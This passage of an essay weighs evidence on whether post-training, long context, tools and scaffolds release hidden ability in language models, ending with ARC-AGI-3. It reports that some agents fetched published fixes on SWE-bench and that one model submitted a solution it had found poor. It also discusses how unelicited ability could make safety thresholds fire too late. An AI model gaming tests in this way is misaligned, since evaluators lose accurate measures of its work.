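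This lends some support to Aschenbrenner's argument, because a field does not need much coverage in pretraining before practice can build on it, and most office professions have left a great deal of text on the internet. But the models still needed practice in the new setting. Month-long projects are a harder case because, as he concedes in note 29, the internet contains very little reasoning of that length. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest repeatedly choosing new problems just beyond what the model can do, so that its range grows in stages. Developers might eventually train models to do long projects this way, if they can find or build suitable tasks at every length and check the results. That would mean training in field after field, as we would expect on the weak reading of his argument.

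### Base models as agents

Mathematics and programming are unusually favourable to the idea of latent ability because pretraining data is full of both. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the comparison on tasks that require a model to use tools over several turns. It tested 14 pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a base model and its post-trained version, on three benchmarks. The base models used a general scaffold with a simple prompt and lenient parsing of their commands.

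The base models did surprisingly well given many attempts. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the base version of the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 completed more than 85% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the post-trained version. This suggests that METR's 5% for GPT-4's base model may have understated that model's ability. On a test of calling software functions, the general scaffold alone raised the average single-attempt success rate of eight base models from 5.6% to 15.6%, though it made almost no difference on another benchmark.

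The comparison has three weaknesses. For their main tests, Oh and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in the post-trained models that had it. They ran the post-trained models with each benchmark's standard scaffold, because the scaffold that helped the base models made the post-trained models worse. The developers had not fully disclosed how they trained these models, so the results cannot separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other post-training.

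Post-training also made the model succeed more consistently on some tasks, which pass@128 does not measure. The share of WebShop tasks that Gemma solved on all 128 attempts rose from 0% for the base model to 26% after post-training, but the share it failed every time also rose, from 12% to 44%. Which version is more useful again depends on whether anyone can check many attempts.

### When "present" means almost never

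Most of these experiments used open models with between 100 million and 35 billion parameters, and most tested mathematics or code. The comparison requires access to a model before and after training, which outsiders seldom have for the leading commercial systems. The answer may also depend on a model's size. Oh and colleagues found that on WebShop the smallest Gemma base model had not overtaken its post-trained version after 128 attempts, while the largest overtook its version after about three. If this pattern continued, the biggest models would have the most unused ability, as Aschenbrenner supposes, but nobody has shown that it does. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calls its evidence for sharpening "decisive", but the experiment cost about three dollars and tested one 14-billion-parameter model, whose pass@1 had risen by only 2.1 points.

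A more basic problem is deciding when an ability counts as "present", since even random typing would eventually succeed. Yue and colleagues point out that their base models succeeded within 1,024 attempts, which is practical. That is a reasonable answer for a contest problem with a known solution, but it is less helpful for long tasks, where small chances of error at each step compound.

Suppose a project requires 100 correct decisions in a row, with no chance to repair a mistake. A model that makes each decision correctly 90% of the time will complete the project about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises that figure to 99%, the model will complete the project about 37% of the time. On a test of short problems, this improvement would look like sharpening, because the model has only become more reliable at decisions it already usually got right. People and models can correct some mistakes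 in real projects, so the true numbers would be less extreme. But training that seems to add almost nothing new on short problems can still enable a chatbot to finish long jobs that it would almost always have failed before.

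## Experiments with longer context and outside tools

Training changes a model's parameters, but developers can also give a model more to read or a program to use without changing them. Either addition can release an ability the model already had or supply one it lacked.

*Situational Awareness* describes extra context as a large efficiency gain, because a small model with 100,000 tokens of relevant text can outperform a much larger one with 4,000. It compares models without tools to people who are not allowed to use calculators or computers.

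### Learning Kalamang from a grammar book

Aschenbrenner illustrates what models can do with context using the example of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no written text. Google put a Kalamang grammar, a word list and example sentences into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Computer Weekly reported that the grammar, by the linguist Eline Visser, was 573 pages long. According to Google's announcement, as quoted by BGR, the model learned to translate "at a similar level to a person learning from the same content".

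The usual score for such translations, chrF, measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) gives the scores for English into Kalamang as 59.1 for Gemini and 57.0 for the human learner, a linguist. But *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) describes the model as falling short of the person. The comparison is too small to establish which translated better, with only one learner and about 50 short sentences in each direction. When Shaw and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4.1, the standard deviation of its score was about three points, more than the gap between Gemini and the linguist.

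Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, asked which of the materials helped the model translate. They split Visser's book into its translated examples, including word pairs, and its grammatical explanations, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper relative of the model Google had tested. They scored the translations with chrF++, which also takes some account of word order.

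| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Translated examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |

The examples make up less than a fifth of the book but account for nearly all of its benefit. The whole book still scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone when translating into Kalamang, but the gap fell to 0.7 when the researchers put the examples in a consistent format with word-by-word glosses. Scores closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. The book's explanations were better than nothing because of the words they happened to contain, and they made no significant difference beyond that.

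GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern. Shaw and colleagues report chrF scores of 44.7 with the grammar alone, 56.7 with the examples alone and 58.2 with both. A small translation model that Aycock and colleagues trained on the book's examples scored 34.2 chrF++ when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book.

These results undermine the claim that the model learned from the book as a person would, even though its score was similar to a person's. Aycock and colleagues cite research showing that people learn this kind of task more efficiently when someone explains the examples, whereas the models did about as well without the explanations.

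But a grammar may not help people much either. Shaw and colleagues gave a linguist a grammar and dictionary of Kanuri, a language of the Lake Chad region. The linguist translated 102 English sentences, analysing each one and looking up the relevant sections, and scored 19.3. GPT-4.1 scored 19.2 with only the dictionary and the grammar's examples, and native speakers also rated the two similarly.

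In the Kalamang case, the model already had a general ability to pick up patterns from examples, but it did not know the language's words or sentence patterns. The longer context window made room for materials that supplied both, so the model could apply that ability to Kalamang.

### Following written rules

Aschenbrenner's plan to "onboard" models by loading a company's documents into the context depends partly on whether models can also learn from explanations. Some of those documents will be finished work that a model can imitate, but others will be rules with no examples.

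Petty and colleagues tested this with pairs of invented languages, so the models could not rely on anything they had seen in training. They gave models a complete set of rules linking the two languages and a sentence to translate. GPT-5 was almost perfect with the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Its accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached the several thousand rules a human language might need, and it also fell once sentences were longer than about 20 words. Models can therefore apply written rules, contrary to what the Kalamang results might suggest, but not yet reliably at the scale of a real language. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) reports that models benefit from grammatical information when given a reliable analysis of the sentence, but struggle to produce the analysis themselves.

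Training can improve this skill. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model for good translations from other languages. The prompt always included dictionary entries, example sentences and, where available, grammar passages. The model's chrF score for translation into Kalamang, which was not in the training data, rose from 25.6 to 34.6. Without the materials, the trained model scored only 16.9, so it had mostly become better at using them. Training the same model to imitate correct translations worked better for the languages it was trained on, but made it worse than the original model on four of the five unseen languages.

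The reinforcement learning result shows that practice transferred to new languages, though within one kind of task. Grammar passages remained the least useful material. Removing them from both training and testing lowered performance by 1.5 points, compared with 7.3 for the example sentences and 8.4 for the dictionary.

### What happens as the context fills

A model with a million-token context window may not use all of it equally well. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026) reported that all 26 models it tested did worse at answering questions about documents with 128,000 tokens of text than with 32,000. The median drop was 10.4 percentage points. Most models also invented answers more often about things the documents did not mention. Performance depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the length of the text. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For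 Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found that several leading models did well on its basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their scores collapsed when the tasks became harder.

*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, October 2026) separates three things that a model might do with a long text: recall a fact, keep track of something that changes, or learn a pattern from many observations. An employee needs all three, for example to find a client's address, know which version of a contract is current and learn what the client tends to object to. The paper reports tests of 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens.

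Leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 had close to perfect recall at 512,000 tokens. But on three of the tracking tasks, including a long version of the cup-swapping puzzle, leading models were often no better than simple baselines such as guessing. On pattern learning, where more observations should help, some models improved at first, but their scores fell as the input grew further. Some open models' scores dropped by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens.

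The rules of the test explain part of this. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, and allowed reasoning models about 16,000 extra tokens for thinking. One model used up those tokens writing out the cup swaps one by one. A short program could have tracked the swaps, so the scores understate what an agent with a code interpreter can do. A program is less help in tracking a client's changing wishes, because they don't come as a list of explicit steps.

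Longer context windows help with extended work. In *EdgeBench*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 long tasks, once with a window of 200,000 tokens and once with a million. Both versions could keep files and notes outside the window. The larger window raised the score by 5.8 points on a 100-point scale after two hours and by 4.4 points after twelve, a moderate gain for a window five times the size. Because only the window size differed, this is unusually direct evidence that the shorter window had limited the model's performance.

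### What a calculator contributes

*When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) distinguishes tools that do what a model could in principle do alone, such as solving an integral, from tools that provide information a model could not otherwise have, such as the current weather in a particular city. A calculator belongs in the first group.

Suppose a firm leases 37 vans at £412.50 each a month for 26 months, with an 8% discount after the first 12. To find the cost, the model has to enter something like

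37 × 412.50 × (12 + 14 × 0.92).

The calculator returns 379,731. If the model applies the discount to all 26 months, the calculator will return 365,079 just as reliably.

A simple formula shows what a gain from the calculator measures. Let *c* be the chance that the model uses the calculator, *e* the chance that it enters the right calculation, and *u* the chance that it gets the answer right unaided. If it calls the calculator equally often on easy and hard problems, and copies the results correctly, then

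success = c·e + (1 − c)·u,

and the gain over working unaided is c·(e − u).

A model that solves half of a set of problems unaided, sets up 90% of them correctly and uses a calculator 80% of the time would gain 32 percentage points from having the calculator. The calculator partly releases an ability the model already had, because the model understood many of the problems it got wrong through bad arithmetic, but the arithmetic itself comes from outside the model. The size of a gain from tools is a poor measure of hidden ability, because this gain would fall to zero if later training raised the model's unaided score to 90%, even if the model used the calculator as well as before.

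Researchers can check how much a tool contributes by replacing it with a placebo. *How Much Do Structural Tools Help Small Coding Agents?* (2026) did this for models that had to find the relevant parts of a program. All had a basic text search. Some also had tools that returned information about the program's structure, and others had placebo versions without the useful information. For most models, the placebo made no detectable difference.

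The real tools raised accuracy from 11.4% to 21.4% for a model with 4 billion parameters, but only from 28.9% to 31.4% for one with 32 billion. The information from the tools produced these gains, but it only partly made up for the difference in ability between the models. The smaller model with the tools still did worse than the larger one without them.

Tools can also make results worse. In *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), tools improved accuracy on molecules, graphs and music, where a program could answer much of the question. On mathematics and tables, models still had to combine the values the tools returned, and most did worse than when they reasoned without tools.

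### The same models with and without tools

Web search can add little to leading models' performance on hard questions. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of knowledge across academic disciplines, compared five leading models with and without their developers' own search tools in June 2026. All five improved with search, by 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points. GPT-5.4 at medium reasoning effort rose from 48.6% to 50.3%. The weakest and strongest of the five gained the most, so the benefit did not steadily shrink as models got better.

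Search mainly helps when a model lacks a fact that it can find online. The gains may have been small because few of the errors came from lacking such a fact, or because the models searched badly. The overall scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 on abstract puzzles about patterns in grids, given as either images or text. Running Python code helped o3 a lot with the images, probably because it could use image-processing software to read them. With text, more reasoning effort helped more than Python did. Much of the gain on images therefore seems to have come from seeing the puzzle correctly, not from understanding the pattern better.

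### Whether workarounds hide a missing ability

A system that succeeds with a long context or a search tool may still lack an ability that people have. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) call such workarounds "capability contortions". They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score models on ten broad abilities taken from research on human intelligence. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, but both it and GPT-4 scored 0% on storing new long-term memories.

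Hendrycks and colleagues argue that developers use huge context windows to make up for the missing long-term memory. A model has to reread a company's procedures each time because it does not learn them. They say that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention and will not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. In their view, search tools similarly make up for unreliable recall of what the model learned in training, and hide its lack of a lasting record of its own experience. They suggest that real long-term memory might need a new component that keeps adjusting the model's parameters as it works. Such a component would add an ability, whereas Aschenbrenner's proposal for onboarding relies on very long context, the first of the workarounds that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

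One reply is to judge a system by what it gets done. People also rely on notebooks and calculators, and we don't consider an accountant less capable for using a spreadsheet. Aschenbrenner uses this kind of standard for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues leave room for it, because they say their score measures human-like cognition and does not directly predict automation, so a system could fail their test and still replace an office worker.

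The two sides disagree about whether the workarounds will keep working over long projects. *EdgeBench* offers some support for the workarounds. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours and kept its files and feedback, compared with 36.1 when only the best of six separate two-hour attempts counted. The model used its experience without any change to its parameters. But 12 hours is much shorter than the weeks that Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind, and the *LEAPS* results suggest that keeping track of changes becomes harder as the record grows.

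How a system remembers matters most in jobs where it hasn't been tested yet. An assistant that looks up last month's correction every time will seem to have learned it, until its notes get too long or a search misses the correction.

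## Controlled comparisons of scaffolds on the same model

An assistant that works from notes needs software to control when it searches them, what goes back into its context and when it stops, and that software is part of its scaffold. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, describes how a scaffold's design affects what a model sees, which actions it can take, and whether its errors spread or get corrected. Aschenbrenner counted scaffolds among the ways to unhobble models. If scaffolds release general ability, a good one should help most models on most tasks. Researchers can check this by running the same model in several scaffolds.

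### One question in two scaffolds

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) described the simplest design still in wide use. The model writes a thought and an action, the scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the context, and the model reads all of it before writing again. In one example, the model is asked for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. It can search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase on that page, or finish with an answer.

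1. The first thought sets out what to find, and the first action searches for "Colorado orogeny". The scaffold returns the start of the page, which does not mention an eastern sector.
2. The next action looks up "eastern sector" on the page. The result places it in the High Plains.
3. A search for "High Plains" finds two regions with that name.
4. A search for "High Plains (United States)" gives the elevations, and the last action submits "1,800 to 7,000 ft".

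People wrote this sequence by hand as one of several worked examples in the prompt, and the model had to follow the pattern on new questions. In the paper's notation, the model chooses its next action aₜ from the context

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),

where each o is an observation, meaning something the scaffold returned. A thought brings back no observation. It only adds to the context, so it works like a chain of thought spread out between actions.

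On questions like this one, Google's largest PaLM model scored 27.4% with ReAct, 25.7% with actions but no thoughts, and 29.4% with a chain of thought but no searching. In a text-based household game, ReAct beat methods trained on many examples by 34 percentage points. But *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) traced this success to worked examples that closely resembled the test problems, rather than to the mixing of thoughts with actions. The people who chose the examples had supplied information about the task, so less of the success can be attributed to the model.

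In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested a more elaborate design with a planner, an actor and a rater. For the Colorado question, the planner, which has no tools, would list the steps: find the eastern sector, then the region, then its elevation. The actor would do the searches and submit an answer. If it submitted only "7,000 ft", the rater would compare this with the question, reject it and give a reason, and the planner would revise the plan. This scaffold is general because the prompts for these roles contain nothing about geology. The rater has no answer key, so it can catch only mistakes that the model can detect when checking.

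METR's Triframe scaffold uses similar roles earlier in the process. Before every action, an advisor suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. The scaffold carries out only the highest-rated action. In the Colorado example, the raters might save a step by picking the search for "High Plains (United States)" first.

### From Devin to a single tool

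Aschenbrenner's most striking example of a scaffold was Devin, Cognition Labs' coding agent. *Situational Awareness* says that on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone and 14% to 23% with Devin's scaffold. This was not a controlled comparison, although *Situational Awareness* attributes the whole difference to the scaffold. *Introducing Devin*, a post from March 2024, reports a score of 13.8% and quotes a reader who noticed that the other systems had received guidance and Devin had not. Aschenbrenner wrote that he did not know how well Devin worked in practice. His other example was scaffolded GPT-3.5 beating plain GPT-4 on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The LATS scaffold achieved something similar, but it used many more model calls.

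Later models score much higher with a much simpler scaffold. To compare models directly, SWE-bench runs them all in mini-SWE-agent, a plain ReAct loop whose only tool is a command line, and its maintainers do not tune the setup to raise scores. *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026) reproduces results in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the problems, GPT-5.2 solved 72.8%, and even the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 70.0%. By the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 had solved 93.1% of a 391-problem subset with the same scaffold, according to *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026). Liu and Han cut off the agents' internet access because, in early runs, 71% of the attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix.

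These newer scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 problems, so they are not strictly comparable with GPT-4's 2%, but the choice of problems is unlikely to account for such a large rise. Devin's scaffold may have made up for something GPT-4 lacked, but later models need almost no scaffold. Their improvement came from the models themselves, probably in large part from post-training, which also accounted for most of the improvement in METR's 2024 study of GPT-4.

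### Commercial scaffolds against simple ones

Developers now offer elaborate scaffolds for their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR mostly measures time horizons with simpler scaffolds, ReAct or Triframe, and some people suspected that this underestimated the models. In February 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with those from its own scaffolds by repeatedly resampling the data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, which favors Triframe but is not statistically significant.

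The transcripts suggest that the commercial products did no better partly because they are designed for a person to check in on the work, and METR's tasks involve no person. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help to a user who did not exist. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor and submitted it anyway. METR's integrations with the two products were also rough, and a version of GPT-5 tuned for Codex might have done better in Codex. Token limits do not seem to explain the result, since quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed it.

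Liu and Han ran seven models in three coding scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and then repeated many of the runs with nothing changed, a control that most such studies lack. In a typical comparison on the 45 hardest problems, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of 13% of the problems, repeating the run also changed 13%, and switching the model changed 26%. Across four models and a larger set of problems, the average scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

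These are single problems, and a scaffold might matter more when work builds up over time. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested this with chains of 20 programming requests, each building on the code the agent had already written. Ten models in mini-SWE-agent completed an average of 51% of the chains. The paper also tested four of the models in three fuller scaffolds, on 58 chains. None of the 12 combinations beat mini-SWE-agent, and five did clearly worse. GLM-5.3-Flash completed 29 percentage points fewer chains in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent. Changing the model also made a large difference. In mini-SWE-agent, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 39% of the full set and Opus 5.5 completed 67%.

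A single message from outside did help. When agents learned that their work had failed hidden tests and got one chance to repair it, average completion rose from 51% to 59%. The message told them only that the work had failed, not why, but the models could not reliably detect failure themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether finished code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. A rater that judges this poorly will add little to a scaffold, at least on this kind of work.

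### When a scaffold makes a clear difference

Some scaffolds do affect coding scores. In Liu and Han's tests, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds with one Qwen model, probably because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response reached the maximum length, as Claude Code did. Nearly all of the 34 OpenCode attempts cut off this way failed. With a DeepSeek model, however, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest problems.

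The clearest evidence of release comes from a scaffold for models with a small context window. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context and compared two versions of one scaffold. One supplied the whole conversation in order. The other mechanically shortened old tool results as the window filled, and intervened when the model repeated itself or stalled. The second version raised the number of solved problems from 43 to 72 out of 169, and it also helped three other models without any adjustment. Shortening old results adds no information about how to fix a bug, so the models must already have been able to solve the extra problems. However, they needed this help because Lewis had made the window so small, and commercial models now have windows up to 50 times larger.

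### Five models on general assistant tasks

Starace's results look very different. Starace used tasks from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions may require browsing the web, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Besides ReAct and the design with a planner, actor and rater, Starace tested one in which a planner writes a complete plan and an executor carries it out, with no rater. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. The table gives the scores on the harder of the two levels tested, counting crashed runs as failures.

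| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Planner, then executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 42.6% | 22.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 62.0% | 59.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Starace's headline gap of 28 points for Opus, which scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater against 56% with ReAct, leaves out some of the crashed runs. A fault in the connection to Anthropic's service had stopped many Claude runs in the two scaffolds with planners. The fault tended to occur in long runs, after the software had trimmed earlier material from the conversation. If long runs involve harder questions, leaving out the crashed ones inflates the scores of the scaffolds with planners, and the real gap may be between 14 and 28 points.

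Part of the gap between ReAct and the other two scaffolds may also come from their tools. ReAct had a web browser but no text editor, whereas the other two had a search tool and an editor.

Starace also ran every model with its reasoning mode off, mainly to save money. A scaffold that makes a model write a plan before acting may help by making up for some of the missing reasoning. Liu and Han's results offer slight support for this explanation. When they turned off reasoning in one Qwen model, its score on the 45 hardest problems fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but rose slightly in the two fuller scaffolds. With so few problems, this could be chance. If the explanation is right, these models can already do much of what Starace's scaffolds added when their reasoning mode is on.

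Among the Claude models, the rater design raised Opus's score by 14 points and Haiku's by 11, and the gap between these gains widens when the crashed runs are left out. Starace had expected the strongest models to gain least from a better scaffold. Opus's larger gain favours the idea that the scaffolds released an ability instead of supplying it, because a scaffold that did the work itself would probably have helped the weakest model most. Outside the Claude family, the same design made no statistically clear difference.

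### Accuracy and cost

Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks for *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. For a given model, success rates were within 8 percentage points of each other, and with so few tasks, most of the differences could be due to chance. Token use varied much more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, which used the fewest (1.15 million versus 28,000 with a Qwen model).

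The number of turns was similar, so most of the extra tokens came from more text per turn, though the scaffolds also counted tokens differently. With both models, Goose tended to stop when it was stuck, while a third scaffold, OpenHands, more often submitted a wrong answer or ran out of turns. An employer might care about this difference even when the success rates are equal, because someone has to spend time finding a wrong answer that looks finished.

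In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed published results for 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and price. The leaderboard usually runs models in both a general scaffold and one specialised for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, changing the scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price, a saving they compare to two years of falling prices.

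They also asked whether knowing the scaffold or knowing the model helps more to predict a score, once the price and the benchmark are known. They first converted each accuracy p to

log(p / (1 − p)),

because a gain from 94% to 95% often reflects more improvement than a gain from 50% to 51%. On this scale it counts almost five times as much. The price and the benchmark explained about half of the variation in the converted scores. Adding the scaffold to the analysis explained more of the rest than adding the model did.

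This does not mean that scaffolds matter more than models in general, because stronger models usually cost more, and holding the price fixed therefore removes part of the difference between models. The data are also observational, and most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. According to the leaderboard's page for *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, its costs also ignore savings from caching, the discount that providers give on text they have already processed. Liu and Han found that nearly all the text their agents read qualified for this discount, and that two vendors charged 3% and 29% of the normal price for it. Ignoring the discount exaggerates the cost of scaffolds that repeatedly send a long history.

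Most specialist scaffolds improved accuracy, but Gundlach and colleagues warn that some may be overfitted to their benchmarks, meaning they would help less on other tasks. The same concern applies to scaffolds built for ARC-AGI-3, a newer benchmark of unfamiliar games.

### Why the studies seem to disagree

The size of a scaffold's effect depends heavily on what it replaces. Liu and Han describe a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A bad connection can hide most of what a model can do, so repairing it will look like a huge gain, but improving a scaffold that already works may not bring a similar one. Gundlach and colleagues make a similar point about their baseline, a general scaffold in which the model has to write Python code for every action. They write that many of the scaffolds would have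 looked amazing compared with a baseline that allowed no tools.

The kind of task probably also matters. A model can do most of a programmer's work with a command line alone, using it to search files, edit them and run tests, and developers have trained their models heavily on such work. GAIA's questions require several kinds of tool, and Starace's models had to answer them without extended reasoning, so a scaffold could add much more there than in the coding studies. But the difference is not simply between coding and other tasks, because Liu and Han also tested one model on spreadsheet editing and data analysis and again found no consistent winner.

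Finally, the studies measure different things. Two of them, one by Vats and Golev and one by Liu and Han, found that scaffolds mostly affect how many tokens a model uses. Gundlach and colleagues held price fixed, which turns a saving in tokens into a difference in performance. A scaffold that achieves the same accuracy at a fraction of the cost is valuable, but the saving is not evidence that the model can do anything new.

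### Whether a scaffold's benefits carry over to other models

The studies agree more on whether a scaffold's benefits transfer between models than on how large they are, and few scaffolds help every model. In Starace's experiment, the two scaffolds with planners had identical tools, so comparing them isolates the effect of their design. Without the rater, Haiku did 20 points worse and Gemini did 11 points better. Preliminary measurements by METR suggest that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe. When Gundlach and colleagues compared two scaffolds on GAIA, any two models had only a 58% chance of ranking in the same order under both, little better than the 50% expected if the rankings were unrelated.

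Lewis's method for handling a small context window was an exception, since it helped all four models. On a benchmark of scientific programming, a scaffold built around debugging also made every model cheaper to run and more accurate. Lewis's method probably transferred well because a full context window limited all the models, whereas a fixed division into planning, acting and rating helps some models and hinders others.

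Training can strengthen this dependence. According to Liu and Han, Thangarajah and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on examples from one scaffold lost as much as 29 points when moved to another, while base models varied far less. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic's models do unusually well in Claude Code because the company can develop the two together. If so, the ability comes partly from the combination of model and scaffold, and not just any good scaffold could have drawn it out.

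This counts against the strong reading of Aschenbrenner's argument but does not refute it. If each model needs its own scaffold to show a general ability, someone has to find the right scaffold for each model and test it again when the next model is released.

### Is there a large unused overhang?

In October 2025, people working on AI safety argued online about whether current models have a large "overhang" of ability that nobody has yet drawn out. Those who thought so pointed out that most of GPT-3's known abilities were discovered after its release. They also argued that companies put much more effort into building new models than into studying old ones, so better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning would presumably reveal more in the coming years. They worried that safety rules triggered by a model's level of ability might take effect too late.

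Their opponents thought that the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already brought out much of the ability that was easy to reach. One argued that METR's attempts to get more out of GPT-4 in 2024 had achieved less than waiting six months for the developers to improve their post-training. Another said that models often failed because their thinking was shallow, which a scaffold could do little about. A person could often get a better result by writing a detailed prompt for the task, but was then doing part of the work.

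The believers had a good reply: the success of reasoning models showed that better post-training could have improved earlier models a lot. One doubter accepted this but thought it unclear how much room for improvement remained. Another allowed that models might still have unused ability on messy tasks, where success is hard to check, because developers had worked less on them.

Coding experiments from 2026 mostly support skeptics of scaffolds. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 problems in the current version of Claude Code and in a version from a year earlier, and the number solved differed by at most one. They also cite a study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues, which found that 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement with a fixed model but nearly doubled token use.

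These experiments all compare existing scaffolds. They show that today's popular designs perform similarly on today's coding tests, which would also be true if they all missed the same improvement. A safety evaluator has to worry about the best scaffold anyone will build during a model's lifetime, and comparing current scaffolds can't put an upper limit on how well that one will perform.

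## ARC-AGI-3: the same models with and without retained reasoning

A model tends to score about the same on coding tests with any good scaffold, but in 2026 a change of scaffold raised a leading model's score on a set of puzzle games from 62.7% to 99.9%. The main change was that the new scaffold stopped deleting the model's earlier reasoning. It gave the model no information about the games.

The games make up ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in a series based on François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, described the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

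### Games without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn, such as pressing a direction key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules, the controls or the goal. In one game, g50t, rewinding creates a "ghost" that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to plan routes so that ghosts hold switches open. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones. The designers avoided letters, numbers, cultural symbols and anything too close to an existing video game.

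Anyone can play the 25 public games. ARC Prize keeps 55 "semi-private" games for testing commercial models and another 55 for its annual competition. Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished on first sight.

The score for a level compares *a*, the number of actions the model takes, with *h*, a typical number for people who completed the level:

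level score = (h / a)².

If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 25% on that level. At 50 actions it scores 4%, and ARC Prize stops the attempt at that point. A model can get a small bonus for beating people on a level, but no game can score above 100%. Later levels count for more, so a model that matched people on the first four levels of a five-level game and failed the last would score 67%.

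Very different play can produce the same score. A model that finished every level with 26% more actions than people would score about 63%, and so would one that played 63% of the games perfectly and completed no levels in the rest. A large rise in score may therefore mean that a model wastes fewer moves, or that it solves games it could not solve before.

### The Duke scaffold

When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 led the official ranking with 0.50%. Researchers at Duke University had built a scaffold that let a model run Python code to search and process the record of its moves. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of a game called TR87 but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

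ARC Prize concluded that models could read the grids well enough, and that success with an engineered scaffold on "seen" games does not carry over to unseen ones. The two results support the first conclusion much better than the second. ARC Prize says the researchers it hired to build scaffolds had access only to ls20, ft09 and vc33, so TR87 and BP35 were both new to them, and their scaffold worked on one but not the other.

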